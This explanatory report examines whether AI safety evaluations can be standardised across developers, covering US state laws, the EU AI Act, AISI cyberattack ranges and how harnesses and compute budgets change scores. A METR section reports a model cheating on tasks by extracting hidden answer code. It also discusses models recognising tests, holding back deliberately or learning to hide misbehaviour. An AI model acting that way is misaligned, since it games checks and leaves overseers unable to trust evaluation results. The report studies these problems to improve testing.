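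The federal government may have more influence through a voluntary review before release. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, officials can examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before the public gets them, Newsday (2026) reported. By September, the government had not published which models were eligible or how it reviewed them, according to Scripps News. A developer can't cite a test in a public safety case without knowing what it measures or what result the government considers acceptable, even if the test is excellent.

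#### Illinois

Illinois has a binding law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, such a developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, so a common test could become relevant if a standards body adopted one.

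The developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the law doesn't specify which standards those are.

This will make it harder for a company to ignore its own promises. But as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it, the audits confirm compliance with the companies' own standards. If a developer's framework relies on a poor test and the developer runs it as promised, the auditor could reasonably report full compliance. A drug regulator would also ask whether the measurement could support the claim.

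#### California

California came closer to adopting common standards. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification.

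A later version replaced this scheme with a state commission that would develop standards for assessing AI models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced standards would have reflected the best new methods. The commission could have decided that certain evaluations were good enough for every developer in California.

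Legislators then dropped the commission as well. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges the applicant's competence and independence. Designation may give an organisation's proposed methods some weight, but two designated organisations can use different tests for the same risk.

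Developers don't have to hire any of these organisations. The law also provides that the state doesn't endorse any AI model. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant but doesn't decide the case. This rewards developers much less than a presumption of reasonable care would. The agency has until 2028 to set its requirements, so nobody can yet tell whether the organisations will settle on similar tests.

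California's other law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 before offering or carrying out an AI audit that the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't accept an audit if a financial interest would impair their independence, or seek a job with the company they are auditing. The state can remove auditors that break the rules.

#### Europe and the industry's own body

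The EU's AI Act provides the closest legal parallel to qualification. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Regulators presume that a developer who follows a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, meets the obligations that standard covers. A standard that named a test and its conditions could therefore do much of what qualification does for a biomarker.

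Until such a standard applies, a developer can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. The July 2025 code is closer to product-specific acceptance, because a developer that signs it has to justify its own criteria for acceptable risk and report on its model to the European Commission's AI Office. EU law therefore provides for common tests but leaves much to each developer in the meantime.

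In the United States, the industry may try to create its own standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies reportedly plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to model it on FINRA, as Hassabis suggested (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

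FINRA's power comes from federal law, which generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join it. Without such a law, an AI body could recommend a test and expect its members to use it, but it couldn't force Meta to use the test if Meta didn't join. No court or regulator would have to accept the result. The body's founders would also have to agree on tests that might make their own models look worse than a competitor's.

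### Reporting rules, registered auditors and secret tests

The least demanding step lawmakers could take is to set a reporting standard. Each developer would still choose its own tests but would have to describe them in the same way as other developers, so lawmakers wouldn't need to decide which tests are good enough. Illinois has started to do this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must be machine-readable so that others can check the claims more easily.

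A good reporting standard would also cover elicitation. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, it has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred. One developer could report 5 per cent and another 99 per cent for equally dangerous models. A reader who knew the number of attempts would at least see why the results differed. The standard could also require developers to list the tests they ran but left out of the safety case, which would make it harder to report only the favourable ones.

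Registering auditors is more demanding, because a public body must decide who is competent and independent. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It also rules out ownership by an AI company, payment that depends on the findings, and other significant business with the company. Desai wants minimum qualifications, clear methods and independent review of the assessors' work. She cites a new service that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter.

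But a competent auditor will still get bad results from a bad test. California's approach is like licensing a laboratory without qualifying the biomarker it measures. That makes sense while the tests change every few months, since a good auditor can replace a broken test without waiting for a new law. It also gives auditors a lot of discretion, and a developer may look for the auditor whose methods suit it best. If California's agency published which tests each designated organisation used and how often the tests gave different results, it would learn which tests deserved wider acceptance.

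The third possibility is for a public institute to keep a set of tests that developers never see. It would run them on every leading model under the same conditions and publish the results, along with a context of use and evidence for what the scores mean. Developers couldn't choose their own measure or train on the questions, and readers could compare the models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could do this work, as could the American officials who review models before release or the standards body that Hassabis proposes.

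The institute would need access to each model with its safeguards switched off, or it might measure only how often the model refuses. It would also have to keep writing new questions, because a developer may be able to read any question sent to a model on its computers. Even a secret question may therefore be safe to use only a few times. The institute could publish old questions as it replaced them, which would let outsiders check some of its work.

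A government that keeps its test questions secret can and should still publish the rules. The ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework behind the federal review and to develop it openly. Developers would need to know which risks the tests cover, what result would cause concern and how to challenge a mistake. Otherwise, a developer whose model did badly couldn't tell whether to change the model or dispute the test. A drug sponsor has a similar problem when a refusal letter doesn't separate doubts about the biomarker from doubts about the drug.

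## Whether an evaluation validated on one model holds for another

A DXA scan measures bone density the same way whichever company made the patient's drug, but an AI evaluation's measurement can depend on who made the model. During an evaluation, a model has to interpret instructions, use tools and keep track of what it has already tried, and developers train their models to do these things differently. A procedure that suits one company's model may therefore make another's look weaker than it is.

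The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from several developers on the same simulated cyberattack, which makes the test useful for studying whether an evaluation validated on one model holds for another.

### A context of use for a simulated attack

In the test, called "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network is a fairly easy target because the model starts with access to it, nobody defends it, and AISI built in a route to success.

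AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

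A context of use for this test might read as follows, with computing budget measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

> This test simulates an attack on a small, undefended corporate network to identify general-purpose AI models that can take over such a network without human help once inside. The tester runs a fixed version of the model 10 times with safeguards off, through a standard agent program with command-line tools, for up to 100 million tokens per run. Any complete takeover supports requiring cyber safeguards before release. Failure in all 10 runs does not show that the model is safe.

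This fits the FDA's 500-character limit. The decision resembles one OpenAI made in July, when it treated GPT-5.6 Sol as having "High" cyber capability and gave it matching safeguards (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Several terms could change if another developer used the test.

| Term | AISI's tests | What could change at another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One checkpoint | The developer may update the model after the test |
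| Tools | A simple agent program | The developer's own product may have better tools and memory |
| Computing budget | Up to 100 million tokens per run | The model may need more tokens to show its full ability |
| Number of attempts | Usually 10 | Attackers can afford more attempts with a cheaper model |
| Safeguards | Off | The developer may refuse to provide a version without them |
| Decision | Helps governments to prepare | The developer may want to use the result to justify a release |

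The safeguards term has already come up in practice. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the same attack with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 and 7 of 10 for the best American models. The American models ran with their safeguards disabled, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking. The comparison therefore seems fair, because refusals should not have lowered any model's score.

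The number of attempts matters more when a model is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $850, an attacker could make ten attempts with Opus 4.6 or about 700 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did much worse on this test, but a cheap model with a low success rate could still be dangerous.

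### What ten failures can show

Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at the full budget before April, and neither completed the attack. A developer might want to cite such a result as evidence that its model can't do it.

Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate:

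*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A reviewer who knew only that a model had failed all ten attempts could not rule out a success rate of 26 per cent. In this case there is other evidence that the rate was lower, because Opus 4.6 completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps.

It takes 59 failures in a row to lower the bound to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent. At $85 a run, 299 attempts would cost about $25,000, which a leading developer could easily afford. But the bound would still apply only to the conditions of the test, and not to a larger budget or a better agent program.

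Small samples also make it hard to compare models. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints had been equally capable, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would still have appeared about 37 per cent of the time. AISI had a better reason to think the later checkpoint was stronger, because that checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never completed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which describes an open set of simulated networks for testing AI attackers, also reports that results vary a lot from run to run.

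### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out for itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9 per cent with another.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's private reasoning, and it condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. The two headline scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, but this doesn't explain the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent.

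OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages as the game went on. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI wants tests to use the settings that its customers use.

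ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. This is reasonable if the aim is to rank models. In a safety case, however, the higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker will use whatever set-up works best. A standard set-up also isn't necessarily neutral, since it may remove something that one developer's model learned to rely on in training and another developer's model hardly needs.

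Readers can easily lose track of which set-up produced a score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

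### How the computing budget changes the ranking

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by AISI researchers, provides the most systematic evidence on elicitation. It covers up to 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones. In the main experiment, six models attempted five of the benchmarks with the same agent program. They had far more tokens than usual and could submit answers repeatedly, but only in one of the two conditions did they learn whether each answer was correct.

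The benefit of extra tokens depended on the benchmark and the model. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder problems and solved them more reliably. An evaluation with a token budget that was large enough for last year's models may therefore understate the ability of this year's models.

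Scores also depended on feedback and on how the budget was divided. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether the models were right and 9 points without it. Splitting the budget across ten separate attempts also improved the average score on that test considerably. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newer models did worse with a split budget than with the whole budget spent on one long attempt.

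The Last Ones shows the same problem between two checkpoints of one model. AISI found that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later checkpoint levelled off before that point, close to the top of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but apparently because it was too weak to get further. A limit of 100 million tokens was therefore probably too low to measure the first checkpoint, but enough for the later one and Sonnet 4.5.

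A test body can't solve this just by removing the token limit. For a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the trend. A regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model is would need the larger budget, even if it made the model harder to compare with older ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, which would serve both purposes.

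### Cheating and recognising the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same kind of agent program.

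The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

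If a model hardly ever cheats, all three scoring rules produce nearly the same result. Someone who validated the tasks on such a model could overlook the scoring rule, and the next developer, whose model cheats more often, would find that its result depended on which rule it used. A context of use should therefore specify the rule in advance. The right rule also depends on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. Extracting hidden source code doesn't show that a model can write good software, but it is relevant to whether the model could break out of a restricted environment. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even a fixed scoring rule may not make two developers' results comparable.

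A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often either occurred. Those rates would help in comparing models' test results. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 10 per cent of real tasks, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. The first recognises 40 per cent of tests, so it misbehaves in 6 per cent of all tests. The second recognises 90 per cent, so it misbehaves in 1 per cent. The second would look six times safer, although the two are equally dangerous in use.

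A model knowing that it is being tested is mainly a problem for tests of how it tends to behave. In The Last Ones, the testers tell the model to attack, so this knowledge gives it less reason to act differently. But a model could still hold back on purpose, and it might be hard to tell whether ten failures were deliberate or came from a lack of ability.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of misbehaviour could then mean different things for two successive models from the same company. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't establish whether a model behaves better or has learned to hide its misbehaviour, because that requires deep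 access to the developer's internal systems.

### Fixing the procedure and checking each model

A supporter of qualification can accept all this and still want a public body to qualify the procedure. That body could qualify the simulated network, the scoring rule, and the minimum budget and number of attempts, much as Fakhouri would have the FDA qualify an assay separately from its clinical meaning. Each developer would then have to show that the procedure suits its own model.

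For The Last Ones, a developer might run its model with both the standard agent program and its own, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. The developer would raise the budget until the results stopped improving. Someone would also have to read the records of failed attempts to separate failures of ability from those caused by refusals or broken tools. If four of ten failures were refusals, only six would be evidence about ability, and the upper bound on the success rate would rise from 26 to 39 per cent.

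The developer might not need to repeat all of this for every small update. METR applied its earlier conclusion about GPT-5 to a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It believed the new model was a low-risk incremental improvement, with no important changes to what it could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. METR also measured the new model's time horizon rather than rely on those conditions alone. A public body could publish similar conditions and require a full check whenever a model failed to meet them.

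The comparison with assays is limited because a laboratory can check an assay with a sample that contains a known amount of the protein, but nobody has a model whose true ability is known. Researchers could partly address this by training a model to hide a skill it had already shown, then checking whether a developer's elicitation method recovers the skill. If it does, the method can uncover one kind of hidden ability, though perhaps not the kind that the next model has.

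A fixed procedure can also contain a fault that nobody notices until a stronger model is tested. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to success. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the start of the attack easier than AISI intended.

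The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the network, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. If AISI had validated the test only on weaker models that never got into the network, it might not have found the fault. A qualified procedure would therefore need a new inspection after each large advance in model ability, as well as a check that it suits each new model.

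### What evidence across models would have to show

To qualify a procedure for every developer, a public body would need to know whether the same score means roughly the same thing for different companies' models. Researchers could start by taking models from four or five developers and testing each model twice, once with the standard agent program and once with the best one its developer can provide. If the choice of program seldom changed which models passed the threshold, the procedure would be fairly robust.

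Researchers would also need to measure an outcome outside the test, as SABRE did with fractures. For The Last Ones, this might be success against realistic, defended networks that weren't used to design the test. They could estimate how well the test predicts that outcome using every developer's models except one company's, then check whether the prediction holds for that company's models. If it doesn't hold, the test might still be useful within one developer's safety case, but a public body would have little basis for qualifying it for everyone.

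McFadyen and colleagues provide part of the first kind of evidence. They show how budgets and feedback affect successive models from two developers, but they used only one agent program and didn't compare the scores with an outside outcome. Their data on The Last Ones come from earlier tests, which they did not run under the main experiment's controlled conditions.

The joint British and American assessment adds models from other developers and a second test. On both The Last Ones and ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another model that anyone can download, and worse than the leading American models. The two tests put the models in the same order, which is mildly encouraging. But both are artificial tests of cyberattacks, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts attacks on real networks.

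Other results agree less well. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked the skill for one step or couldn't keep up a long attack. AISI also hadn't adapted its set-up to the downloadable models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Checking each model would require finding out why it got stuck and whether the set-up underestimated it.

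Two evaluators can also get different results from the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risks, reports no successful attacks by Astra on "fully hardened" targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, but Astra solved it every time. The targets were different, so both results can be right. But a regulator that had qualified a test for "hardened networks" would have to define the term much more precisely before it could use either result to support a decision.

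AISI plans to run Zero Energy with other companies' models, which will show whether those models fail for the same reasons as GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs will not measure how well the test predicts attacks on a defended company, because Zero Energy has automated protection but no security team.
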